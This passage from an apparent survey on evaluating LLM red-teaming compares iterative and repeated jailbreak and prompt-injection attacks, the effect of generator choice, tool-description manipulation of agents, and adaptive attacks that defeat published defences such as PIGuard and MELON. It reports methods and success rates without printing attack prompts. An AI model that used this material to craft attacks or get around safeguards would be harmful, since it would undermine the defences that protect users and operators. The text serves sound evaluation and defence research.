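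A third kind of attack in the study, six fixed templates that disguise or reframe the request, also used no feedback. The templates succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Against Opus 4.8, persuasion was about 18 times as successful as the templates, while tree search was less than three times as successful as persuasion. The choice among attacks without feedback therefore made a larger relative difference on this target than the step from persuasion to search, although Franco's headline contrast is between "adaptive" and "static" attacks.

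Iterative refinement, the study's other attack with feedback, could send up to 96 messages per goal and was tested on only some of the topics. On cybersecurity goals against Opus 4.8, it succeeded 18.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for tree search and 7.0% for persuasion. On criminal and economic goals, it only matched persuasion, at 4.8% and 4.9%, despite the extra messages.

### Repeating the first attempt instead of revising it

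In tests of their monitors for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues directly compared revising an attack with repeating it. They randomly chose 100 harmful requests and ran the iterative attack 20 times on each, with a different random seed each time. Each run had up to ten turns. In each turn, the generator rewrote the request using a record of its earlier versions, whether each had passed the monitor, and whether the reply had been harmful.

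The first turn of every run is a single-pass attack, because the generator has no results yet. The researchers used these first turns to calculate what independent repetition would have achieved. If M of the N first turns succeed on a request, the estimated chance of at least one success in T independent tries is

1 − (1 − M/N)^T

This is the repeated-sampling formula with the observed success rate in place of the true one. They calculated it for every request, added up the results, and compared the total with the iterative attack's actual success after the same number of turns. Repeated sampling did better at every number of turns above one. They then dropped revision from their main tests.

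Such an estimate tends to be too low, as Feng and colleagues found for the same formula, and here that favours the iterative attack. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^T flattens as p grows, so an observed rate that is too low by chance reduces the estimate more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it. Suppose the true chance per try is 5%, so that at least one of ten tries succeeds 40% of the time. With 20 first turns, the number of successes varies between experiments, and the estimate averages only about 34%. In more than a third of experiments, all 20 first turns fail and the estimate is zero. Actual repetition would therefore tend to beat the iterative attack by more than Kramár and colleagues calculated.

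The researchers could have avoided this by counting sets of attempts, the unbiased method described earlier, because they had 20 first turns and needed at most ten.

Repetition still beat revision for every number of turns after Kramár and colleagues improved the generator's instructions. They optimised the instructions with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly has language models propose changes and keeps those that score well. This raised the success rate of a single turn from 20% to 26%. Feedback from many attacks thus improved later first attempts through the instructions, while feedback from a failed run did little to improve the next message in that run.

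The iterative attack did slightly better than calculated repetition in one variant, in which the generator also received three randomly chosen successes and failures from earlier turns of other runs. Collecting those examples had required sending messages to the target, so each run drew on more feedback than its own ten turns produced. Kramár and colleagues called the gain negligible and judged that it didn't justify the added complexity and computation.

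Unlike Franco's, this comparison holds the goals, target, generator and number of messages fixed. But it covers only one style of attack on one kind of request, and the researchers give the direction of the difference without its size. Since they compare totals over 100 requests, revision may have worked better for some of them. They also point out that their result doesn't contradict the original work on iterative refinement, which reported that the method succeeds within about twenty queries but didn't compare it with repeated first attempts.

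### What better scoring changes

An iterative attack usually includes a model that scores the target's replies. The scores can improve the generator's revisions or help the attacker pick the best message afterwards. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, separated these two effects by changing the scoring model and keeping the generator the same.

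They used the same kind of iterative refinement as Franco, with five streams of five rounds, or 25 messages per goal. The generator was either Vicuna-7B or Llama-3-8B. They then repeated the attack with scoring models of different ability. A judge that took no part in the attack decided afterwards which of the 25 messages had succeeded.

The quality of the scoring model hardly affected the share of goals with at least one success in 25 tries. More capable scoring models did raise the success rate of the single message they ranked highest. Better scores therefore helped to identify a good message but did not lead the generator to write better ones. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need an expensive scoring model during the attack, since they can select the best message at the end.

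In every version of the test, the generator received its earlier messages and the target's full replies, which may already contain whatever a good score would add. The experiment therefore shows that more accurate scores add little for a generator that can read the replies, but not that feedback as a whole adds nothing. To test that, the researchers would have had to withhold the replies too.

Selection matters to an attacker who can practise on a copy of the target, or on a surrogate, and then has one chance to send a message, but not to one who sends all 25 messages to the real target and needs only one to work. Papers should therefore state whether a published success rate counts a success on any of the tries or only on the chosen message.

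Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, compared iterative attacks that used the same generator, Mixtral-8x7B, and sent the same number of messages to the target. Their own attack uses a scoring model to rate several properties of each reply, such as how directly it addresses the goal and how complete it is. Based on these ratings, the attack either refines the current message or switches to another strategy. With ten messages per goal, it succeeded on an average of 84.4% of 100 requests against five open models, compared with 72.6% for tree search and 58.8% for iterative refinement. The researchers credited the differences to the quality of the feedback.

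Richer feedback may have led to better revisions, but two other explanations also fit these results. For each goal, the new attack returns the first message whose score passes a threshold, or the highest-scoring one if none does, and outside judges then evaluate that message. A better scoring model would raise the success rate just by selecting better messages, as it did for Panfilov and colleagues' top-ranked message.

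The second explanation is that the new attack has better openings. It runs six searches in parallel, starting from four different strategies. With only five messages per goal, it already led the strongest competitor by 12 to 14 percentage points on three of the open models. If the searches take turns, the first six messages are all openings, each written before the generator has seen any reply in that search. Feedback then could not have improved any of the five messages, and the lead would have come from the choice of strategies and from selection.

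Larger budgets helped mainly against the most resistant target. Going from 10 to 40 messages raised the new attack's average on the open models by only 2.4 points, to 86.8%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, going from 5 to 40 messages raised the attack's score from 14% to 31%. Neither increase shows how much the revisions contributed, because Tan and colleagues did not run the same generator with 40 independent first attempts.

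Panfilov and colleagues compared iterative attacks with one made of independently written texts. For each goal, the generator drew 25 persuasion strategies at random from a list of 40 and wrote one text for each, without seeing any replies. This attack was weaker overall than iterative refinement and tree search, each with 25 tries, but it often did better than both on the better-guarded targets.

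The attacks used the same generators and number of tries but different instructions, so the comparison partly measures how well persuasion works as a strategy. Still, it shows that iterative attacks do not always do better, even with the same number of tries. One possible reason is that a well-guarded target refuses most messages in much the same way, which gives the generator little to learn from. Trying 25 different strategies may then be more useful than reworking a few.

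### Gain by round in attacks on agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a weather service or an email program. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied how a dishonest tool provider could get agents to choose its tool over equally good ones. In each of ten tasks, the agent had five suitable tools, so an unaltered tool was chosen about 20% of the time. A generator rewrote one tool's name and description. It then received the number of times the agent had chosen the tool in 100 requests and wrote another version, for up to ten rounds in total.

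By the end, the selection rate had risen to 81.6% for DeepSeek's chat model and to between 34% and 74% for the other five agents. For every agent except Llama 3.1, most of this gain came with the first rewrite. Later rounds raised the rate more slowly, adding the most for DeepSeek, up to 20 percentage points. Sneh and colleagues conclude that the attack can be effective in a "one-shot setting" but that the best results still require iteration.

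The generator had some information about the target when it produced the first rewrite. The researchers tested the unaltered tool in the first round, so the generator's input included how often the agent chose it, along with some of the users' requests and the descriptions of the competing tools. The input did not include results from an earlier attack, which is the information that an iterative attack adds.

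The slower gains after the first rewrite don't all come from revision. The reported figure is the best selection rate in any round so far, so it cannot fall as rounds are added. Nine independent rewrites would also differ in quality, and the best would beat a typical one, but Sneh and colleagues did not test independent rewrites. The 20-point gain on DeepSeek therefore combines the effects of more tries, selection and revision.

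They compared their attack with one that used no feedback and added four fixed promotional sentences to the end of the tool's description. The table shows how often the agents chose the altered tool.

| Agent | Iterative attack | Fixed addition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 34.0% | 38.1% |
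| Qwen 2.5 | 45.9% | 61.3% |

The fixed addition did better on five of the six agents. It came from earlier research on tool selection, so its developers may have learned what works from other agents, but it was not adapted to these six. Even after ten rounds of feedback, the generator found nothing as effective against Grok 3 Mini. Revising an attack does not always make up for a weak starting idea.

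Information about the task can also matter as much as feedback. In another test on DeepSeek, Sneh and colleagues hid the users' requests and the competing tools from the generator, which saw only the selection rates. The final selection rate fell from about 80% to about 60%, a loss as large as the greatest gain from the later rounds.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback by removing it. The attacks were prompt injections hidden in material that an agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. The generator could plant up to three per task. It normally saw what the agent had done so far, along with its own earlier texts, and could adapt the next injection. The researchers removed different parts of this information while keeping the generator, the agent and the limit of three injections the same.

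| Information given to the generator | Successes in 1,187 cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 460 | 38.75% |
| No update on the agent's behaviour | 437 | 36.82% |
| History from other tasks | 427 | 35.97% |
| No record of its own earlier texts | 425 | 35.80% |
| No history and no record of the task | 351 | 29.57% |

Removing everything lowered the attack success rate by about nine percentage points, which is too much to be chance. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that a generator can use feedback to write better attacks with a fixed number of tries. But not all of the drop comes from losing feedback, because the last version also hid the agent's progress on its task, and knowing that progress would help a generator write a relevant text even on the first try.

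The smaller losses are harder to interpret. The loss was about two points when the generator could not see how the agent had behaved after the previous injection, which is feedback in the strictest sense, and less than three when it received a history from unrelated tasks instead of the real one. With 1,187 cases and a single random seed, differences this small could be chance. If they are real, even an irrelevant history preserved most of the benefit, perhaps because it still prompted the generator to vary its approach. Zhang and colleagues had also trained this generator to use a history, so part of the loss without one may come from the unfamiliar input.

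### How the results fit together

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for a fixed number of tries, feedback cannot hurt an ideal attacker, who can always ignore it. Real generators don't always find the best strategy. A language model that reads its own failed attempts may keep their premise and change only the details, even when starting over would have a better chance. Repeating an attack without feedback can then work better than revising it, as happened in the Gemini experiment, even though the replies contained useful information.

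The value of feedback may therefore depend on the generator and on what the target reveals. Zhang and colleagues' generator was trained to use feedback, while the one in the Gemini experiment worked from instructions. The older attacks on classifiers, such as TextFooler, used precise numerical scores and a search algorithm that could exploit small differences between them. Language models that revise a text after a refusal have less information to use. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of the studies varied these conditions separately.

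A large gap between single-pass and iterative success rates can therefore have several causes. On Fable 5, tree search was 12 times as successful as one persuasive rewrite. Some of that gap appeared before any feedback, and some could have come from sending more messages. The rest might come from revision, but the study has no measurement that isolates its effect. The cause may not matter for estimating the risk from a patient attacker, who will use whatever works, but it does matter for deciding how to test. If repetition explains most of the gap, a researcher can measure it with a larger fixed set of attacks, without running a new search for every target.

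### A fair test

A fair test compares an iterative attack with independent draws from the same generator, which starts afresh for each message. Both versions use the same goals, target, opening instructions and judge, and may send the same number of messages per goal. Both also count success in the same way, either when any message for a goal succeeds or only when the message chosen by the same scoring model does. The only difference is that the generator in the iterative attack sees the results of its earlier messages.

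The Gemini experiment comes closest to this design. It would be better if it estimated repetition by counting, reported the size of the difference, and included other targets and generators. The test by Zhang and colleagues would meet the conditions if the generator without feedback could still see the agent's task. Their shuffled history is a useful addition because it shows whether a generator benefits from the content of the feedback or only from having earlier attempts in its prompt.

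For the same number of messages, revision takes more computation than independent draws because the generator has to read a growing record of messages and replies. Tree search adds calls to a scoring model. An attacker with little computing power might prefer independent draws even if revision has a slightly higher success rate per message. An attacker whose account would be blocked after a few suspicious messages would care only about that rate.

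*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that ordinary success rates treat an attack optimised for 500 steps the same as a single persuasive rewrite, and proposes discounting an attack's success rate according to the number of steps it used. The discount counts only queries to the target after the first one, so it leaves out computation that doesn't involve the target. The discounted rate also depends on how heavily the researcher chooses to discount each step, and it can't distinguish attacks that succeeded because they were revised from those that succeeded because they were repeated.

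Plotting two curves would avoid both problems. One would show the share of goals with at least one success after each number of messages in the iterative attack, and the other would show the same for independent draws. The curves start at the same point because the first messages come from the same instructions. If they stay together, the generator has gained nothing from feedback, but if the iterative curve rises above the other, the gap at a given number of messages is the effect of revision. Both curves can keep rising for a long time, so a researcher who plots only the iterative one could easily mistake the effect of repetition for learning.

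## How the choice of generator changes the result

A fair test of feedback uses the same generator with and without feedback. A test that changes only the generator shows how much the success rate depends on the model that writes the attacks. Most studies can't measure this because they use a single generator. Others change the generator partway through, as Franco did before testing Fable 5.1, which leaves it unclear whether a result comes from the target or the generator. The solution is to test several targets, each on texts from the same set of generators.

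### The referee benchmark

Chen and colleagues used this design in their *Call of Cthulhu* benchmark, published in July 2026. Their generators were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 22 referees came from five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) and ruled on all 5,376 statements. The referees almost never required an unnecessary roll, so the main measure is the false-pass rate, the share of risky statements for which the referee grants success without a roll. It averaged 9.26% across the 22 referees.

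False-pass rates for individual referees ranged from 2.84% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 21.20% for GPT-5.4. Newer models were not reliably better, since the older GPT-5 had a lower rate than GPT-5.4, at 16.73%. Extended reasoning didn't reliably help either. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a rate of 12.70%, compared with 9.96% for the ordinary version. Bad physics and similar arguments were the most effective, at 17.05%, followed by claims of expertise at 9.58% and statements that played down the risk at 6.78%. The game's setting made little difference, with averages between 8.4% and 10.4%.

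The generator mattered almost as much as the referee. The table shows the average false-pass rate for each generator's statements. The paper gives the overall and plain-phrasing rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and the other values follow from its averages.

| Generator | All statements | Plain phrasing | Three persuasive phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.11% | 0.34% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.7% | 3.8% | 10.3% |
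| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.00% | 6.71% | 20.4% |

The headline average of 9.26% depends on which generators the researchers chose. With the same referees, it would have been 12.8% without the GPT-written statements and 5.4% without the Gemini-written ones. GPT-5.4 wrote the least effective statements and was also the most easily fooled referee.

The generators also wrote in different styles. Claude's bad arguments averaged 61.7 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 32.5 for Gemini's and 26.0 for GPT's. Claude tended to use words such as "scientifically" and "biomechanically", while Gemini used more physical detail, with words such as "thermal" and "alkaline". GPT had no obviously distinctive vocabulary. Length alone can't explain the results, since Claude's long statements worked less often than Gemini's shorter ones.

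### Difficult scenes or persuasive statements

This comparison is flawed mainly because each generator also invented its own scenes. If Gemini described dangers less clearly, referees would skip more rolls on its statements however the player phrased them. The plain statements suggest that something like this happened. They contain no persuasion, yet referees wrongly passed 6.71% of Gemini's and only 0.34% of GPT's.

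Which generator was the most effective persuader depends on how its persuasive text is compared with the baseline of plain statements. Persuasive phrasing raised the false-pass rate by 13.7 percentage points on Gemini's scenes, 6.4 on Claude's and 2.4 on GPT's, so Gemini was still the most effective by absolute increase. But persuasive phrasing multiplied the rate by about eight on GPT's scenes and by only about three on Gemini's. GPT's ratio is less certain because its baseline comes from about 29 wrong rulings out of some 8,400, and a few unclear scenes could account for most of them.

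Neither calculation removes the effect of the scenes, because persuasion probably works best where the danger is already debatable. A referee who nearly granted success after the plain statement needs little more persuasion to grant it. The same paragraph of bad physics could therefore add fifteen points on one generator's scenes and two on another's.

The benchmark supports comparisons that hold the scenes fixed, such as two referees on the same statements or two phrasings by the same generator in the same scenes. Researchers can't use it to determine how much of the gap between Gemini and GPT comes from persuasive skill.

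A new experiment could test whether Gemini is more persuasive or its scenes are easier to exploit. Each generator could invent 128 scenes, and all three could then write the four phrasings for each of the 384 scenes. This would produce 4,608 risky statements, the same number as in the existing benchmark. If Gemini's statements still fooled referees most often in scenes by GPT and Claude, Gemini would be the better persuader. If all three generators did best in Gemini's scenes, those scenes would be easier to exploit.

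### Attacks on the generator's own family

Models from the same company may share training data and tendencies, so a generator might be unusually good at fooling other models from that company. Sultana and colleagues' attack on Llama worked better with Llama as the generator than with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's stricter similarity check may partly explain this.

In the referee benchmark, GPT referees wrongly passed 3.53% of GPT's risky statements and 19.30% of those by the other generators. Gemini referees wrongly passed 14.89% of Gemini's and 3.50% of the others'. The obvious explanation is that GPT's statements were easy for every referee to catch and Gemini's were hard, rather than that GPT referees resist their own family's statements and Gemini referees are especially vulnerable to theirs.

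Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted for the average effectiveness of each generator and the average vulnerability of each family. If the two simply multiply, the expected rate is

expected rate = generator's average × family's average ÷ overall average

For Gemini referees judging Gemini's statements, the expected rate is 17.00% × 7.30% ÷ 9.26%, or about 13.4%. The observed rate was 14.89%, which is 1.11 times the expected rate. This ratio was also 1.11 for GPT, but it was 0.88 for Claude. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of a systematic family effect.

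This adjustment makes any family effect look smaller than it is, because the averages include the results being tested. The Gemini referees' average of 7.30% combines three generators, and the 14.89% for their own family accounts for two thirds of it. A cleaner method compares each family's referees with all other referees, first on statements from other companies' generators and then on statements from the family's own generator.

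| Referees | Own family's statements | Other statements | Published ratio | Ratio by the cleaner method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.53% | 19.30% | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Claude | about 4.3% | about 5.7% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 14.89% | 3.50% | 1.11 | 1.40 |

Whether Gemini referees seem especially vulnerable to Gemini's own statements depends on how the failure rates are compared. In percentage points, there is no sign of extra vulnerability. Gemini referees failed less often than the other referees by 2.2 points on statements by GPT and Claude (3.50% compared with 5.69%) and by 2.4 points on Gemini's statements (14.89% compared with 17.33%). In relative terms, they failed 62% as often as the others on GPT and Claude statements and 86% as often on Gemini's. Dividing 86% by 62% gives the ratio of 1.40, which looks like a sizeable family effect.

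The data don't show which scale is right. The benchmark also has only one generator per family, so a peculiarity of Gemini 3.5 Flash would look the same as a trait of all Gemini models. Having two or three generators from each company write for the same scenes would be a much better test.

### Generator capability

Panfilov and colleagues tested many more generators, pairing 22 open models with 29 targets to make more than 600 pairs. They tried each pair on 50 harmful requests with four attacks. Three were the iterative refinement, tree search and feedback-free persuasion described in the previous section, and the fourth was a conversation that gradually approaches the request. For each pair, they calculated the share of requests on which each attack succeeded at least once in up to 25 tries, and kept the highest share.

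The researchers gave every generator extra training to remove its refusals. This caused some generators to answer the harmful requests themselves instead of writing messages to the target. More training on ordinary instructions reduced this behaviour. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law, changed by no more than four percentage points.

The researchers used these scores as their measure of capability. The retrained generators scored between 0.15 and 0.62, where 1 means every answer was correct. A generator's average success rate over the targets rose almost linearly with its score (rank correlation above 0.84). The correlation was strongest for questions on psychology and other social sciences, and weaker for technical subjects. The researchers suggest that good generators may rely on an understanding of people, but they note that a correlation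 can't establish this.

More capable targets were harder to attack. The highest success rate against a target fell gradually as the target's capability score approached 0.62, the best generator's score, and quickly above that. The fitted curve leaves out four early Llama models, which were much more robust than their scores predicted. Their robustness shows that safety training can matter more than general capability.

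The sharp fall may partly reflect differences in testing. The targets above 0.62 were proprietary models, and the researchers didn't run the persuasion or conversation attacks on them because of the cost. Both attacks had done comparatively well against the better-guarded open models. The reported maximum for a proprietary target therefore covers fewer attacks, which could lower it but not raise it. Proprietary models may also have had more safety training, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of capability.

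To describe both trends together, the researchers calculated a capability gap. They used the logit, which turns a proportion p between 0 and 1 into an unlimited scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

capability gap = logit(generator's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fitted a line for each target. The median line was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

Suppose the generator scores 0.62 and the target 0.80. Their logits are 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. The formula gives 1.73 × (−0.90) − 0.79, or about −2.34, which corresponds to a success rate of about 9%. The table gives the predictions for two generators and three targets.

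| | Target scores 0.40 | Target scores 0.62 | Target scores 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator scores 0.62 | 68% | 31% | 9% |
| Generator scores 0.40 | 31% | 9% | 2% |

These rates are for the best attack with about 25 tries per request, so a single text would succeed much less often. The formula is also unreliable for very large gaps. At a gap of −3.5 it predicts a rate of about 0.1%, but the researchers say only that observed rates beyond that point didn't exceed 20%. With 50 requests, one success is a rate of 2%, so the test can't confirm predictions much smaller than that.

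The researchers repeated iterative refinement with 50 requests about catastrophic harms. Success rates were higher for every generator than on the first set of requests, and they rose with capability in a similar way. The rank correlations for this attack were 0.62 on the new requests and 0.67 on the old ones, noticeably weaker than the correlation based on the best of four attacks.

### Why capable generators don't always write harder attacks

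Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger generators don't necessarily write more effective attacks, because GPT-5.4's statements fooled fewer referees than Claude's. This doesn't contradict the trend Panfilov and colleagues found across 22 models, from very small to fairly capable, because that trend may not be visible among three recent models from leading companies. Chen and colleagues also don't report capability scores for their generators, and differences between the scenes could produce almost any ranking of the generators.

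Another difference is that most of the attacks by Panfilov and colleagues used feedback from the target, unlike those in the game study. A more capable generator may learn more from that feedback. The curves in the capability study were less steep for weaker attacks, and the persuasion attack, which used no feedback, was the weakest overall. This suggests that capability matters less without feedback, although the researchers didn't test the same attack with and without it.

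A capable generator may seem less able than it is if it refuses requests, and only Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals. They also counted malformed messages as failed attempts. This is fair for measuring the whole attack, but part of the capability trend may come from better generators following the template more reliably. In the game study, refusals were less likely because the requests were harmless, and reviewers could correct poor statements before any referee read them.

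The studies also combine the results of multiple attempts differently. The game study reports an average over individual statements, while the capability study reports whether the best of several attacks succeeds at least once in about 25 tries. These measures can rank two generators in opposite orders, just as extra tries can reverse the ranking of two targets. A capable generator that varies its ideas might gain a lot from extra tries even if its average is not high.

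Other tests without feedback have also given mixed results. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), the most effective of eight open generators was Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smaller models. The study used 500 passages to test whether two targets stay faithful to a source text. The generator reads a passage and writes questions about it, some with a false premise, such as that the Normans came from southern France. The target is not told that the question is a test, and three other models vote on whether its answer agrees with the passage.

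One possible reason is that a small model writes muddled questions, which could lead to wrong answers even if the questions aren't deceptive. The voting models checked the answers against the passage, so they wouldn't have caught an unfair question.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) also used no feedback but found the opposite trend. Its generators were diffusion models, which fill in words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On the hardest targets, the generator trained on the most text had the highest success rates, and the one trained on the least had the lowest. The paper compared only three generators, so the effect of the amount of training can't be separated from that of their other differences. For example, the weakest had first been trained to write from left to right. Still, the result shows that a better-trained generator can write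 more effective attacks without feedback from the target.

In some iterative attacks, the choice of generator makes little difference. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) introduced TriageFuzz, an attack that repeatedly changes a message and tests it, and ran it with three open generators of 8 to 13 billion parameters and up to 25 queries per request. Success stayed high with all three, and the trends across targets were consistent. The search may compensate for a weaker generator, but the three models were also fairly similar in size, and differences are harder to see when most attacks succeed.

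### Proprietary and open-weight generators

Researchers often use open-weight models as generators because proprietary ones may refuse to write attacks. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A proprietary model usually runs only on its provider's servers.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) includes an early comparison of generators. Each one used the original version of iterative refinement to attack Vicuna-13B, with up to 90 queries per request. The open model Mixtral succeeded on 88% of 100 requests, Vicuna on 78% and the proprietary GPT-3.5 on 69%. GPT-3.5 also needed 28.6 queries per success, compared with 10 for Mixtral. The researchers were somewhat surprised that GPT-3.5 did worst. They suggested that its safety training interfered and that it was easier to make open models follow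 the required format, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap in *MUSE* when they used GPT-4o and then the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 to attack six targets with 50 requests. Both generators received feedback and had ten turns per request. Switching from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3 raised the average success rates of three attacks from 25% to 69%, from 69% to 83% and from 25% to 40%.

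Outright refusal can't explain these differences, because neither generator refused in any of the runs. GPT-4o might still have softened the requests or given up a promising approach too early. Wang and colleagues don't isolate the cause, and both generators date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about newer proprietary models.

A test in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* gives a better idea of how much refusals matter. The researchers asked two versions of Llama 3 8B to paraphrase 100 harmful requests, 2,000 times each, without feedback. One version had its normal safety training, and the other had been modified by another developer to remove its restrictions. The targets were three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained against attacks with a different method: latent adversarial training, Circuit Breakers or MixAT. The table shows the share of requests for which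 at least one paraphrase worked.

| Generator | Latent adversarial training | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with safety training | 34% | 28% | 12% |
| Llama 3 without restrictions | 59% | 41% | 20% |

The ordinary version refused to rewrite many of the requests, which contributed to its lower rates. Refusals might not account for the whole difference, because the modification may have changed the model's writing in other ways. Refusals could have a larger effect in a test with one text per request. A generator that refuses half the time still produces about 1,000 texts in 2,000 tries, but with one try per request, it produces no text for about half the requests.

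Proprietary generators can be effective. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) had two proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini, and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, try to jailbreak other models through conversation. Their overall success rate was 97.14%, according to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024). This combined figure doesn't show whether the proprietary generators did better or worse than the open-weight ones.

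Open-weight generators are easier to preserve than proprietary ones. A researcher can save the exact parameters, and others can generate more texts years later with the same settings. A provider may withdraw a proprietary model or change it under the same name. A dated version name helps while that version remains available. Chen and colleagues give a dated name for GPT-5.5, one of their referees, but only a general name and release date for GPT-5.4, one of their generators. Others can still use the stored statements to repeat the test on new referees. But if GPT-5.4 changes or disappears, nobody can generate new statements with the same model to check whether its low success rate was partly luck.

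The price of the generator is often a minor concern in a single-pass test. In the game study, each generator's statements led to about 39,400 rulings, and a fourth generator would add the same number regardless of its price. The rulings for all three generators took 233 hours of response time in total, so another would add roughly 78 hours, although researchers can run many requests at once.

A better generator can also make iterative attacks cheaper by reducing the number of queries to the target. With Mixtral as generator and Vicuna as target, the 2023 attack cost about $0.026 per success and took 34 seconds. Running an open model locally may require expensive hardware, while a proprietary service charges by use. Panfilov and colleagues used a machine with eight high-end processors and spent about $2,000 on access to closed models.

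### When the ranking of targets changes

In the test by Alotaibi and colleagues, the order of the two targets reversed with two of the eight generators, so researchers can't use just any generator to rank targets. If the generators differed only in strength, switching between them would raise or lower all the success rates but leave the order the same.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* contains a clearer case. The table shows the unrestricted Llama paraphraser alongside two of the diffusion generators, Dream and LLaDA-MoE. None received feedback, and all were tested with the same 100 requests, targets and judge. The standard number of texts was 2,000 per request.

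| Generator | Latent adversarial training | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| Llama 3 without restrictions | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| Average | 53% | 60% | 38% |
| Range, in percentage points | 95 | 61 | 83 |
| Maximum | 98% | 100% | 88% |

The choice of generator changes which defence looks better. Latent adversarial training protects far better than Circuit Breakers against text from Dream, but Circuit Breakers does better by 18 points against text from the Llama paraphraser, and both defences fail almost completely against text from LLaDA-MoE. The reversal is probably too large to be chance, but the Llama texts came from a different method as well as a different model, so the model may not be the only cause. Dream and LLaDA-MoE used the same method, so a difference in method can't explain the change from 3% to 98% between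 them.

The average across generators makes latent adversarial training look slightly better than Circuit Breakers, but this is true for Dream, false for the paraphraser and barely relevant for LLaDA-MoE. Studies should therefore publish the result for every pair, as Chen and colleagues do in a chart of all 66 combinations, and give the number of goals and tries behind each result.

The interaction measures how much the difference in success rate between two targets depends on the generator. It is zero when the difference is the same for both generators. With Dream, the success rate was 36 points higher against Circuit Breakers than against latent adversarial training. With the paraphraser, it was 18 points lower. The interaction is therefore 36 − (−18), or 54 points.

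An interaction in percentage points can also arise because rates can't go above 100% or below zero. LLaDA-MoE's rates are so close to 100% that they can barely differ between targets, however unequal the targets are. Researchers can check whether the interaction remains on the logit scale or with fewer texts per goal, when the rates are further from 100%. A reversal in the ranking, like the one between Dream and the paraphraser, doesn't depend on the scale.

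The range shows how much a target's result depends on the generator. The maximum is the most useful value for security because an attacker needs only one effective generator. Against latent adversarial training, 98% is therefore much better evidence of the danger than 3%, though it is still only a lower bound.

Testing more generators tends to raise the highest measured success rate, even if none is better than the others. Suppose that ten generators each have a true success rate of 10%, and a researcher tests each on 100 goals. By chance, the highest measured rate will average about 15%. Testing new texts from the top-scoring generator gives a fairer estimate of its success rate. The share of goals on which at least one generator succeeds is usually higher than any single generator's rate, partly because each goal gets more tries.

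Repeated runs help separate real differences between generators from luck. *The Great Pretender* (2026) ran each of its attacks with five random seeds to measure how much the generated texts varied. Under the study's strict rule, the success rate can also drop sharply as the number of evaluations per prompt rises from one to ten, because some prompts pass a single evaluation only by chance. If one generator's texts had to pass ten evaluations and another's only one, the first could look weaker even if both were equally good.

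## Defences that pass fixed attack sets and are then tested by adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defence with a fixed attack set and report an attack success rate close to zero. In a re-evaluation, other researchers keep the defended system but replace the stored attacks with an attacker that optimises against it. Besides feedback, the new attacker usually has more tries, a better generator and more knowledge of the defence, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these. It does show whether the low success rate was a good reason to trust the defence.

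### Twelve defences tested again

The best-known re-evaluation is *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

To test agents, the researchers used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with injections planted in the material the agent reads. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidate injections per round, and another model scored the agent's response to each from 1 to 10. Before the next round, Gemini received a selection of earlier texts and their scores. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's standard fixed template on two of the four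 models tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
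| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four are detectors that flag suspicious text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions.

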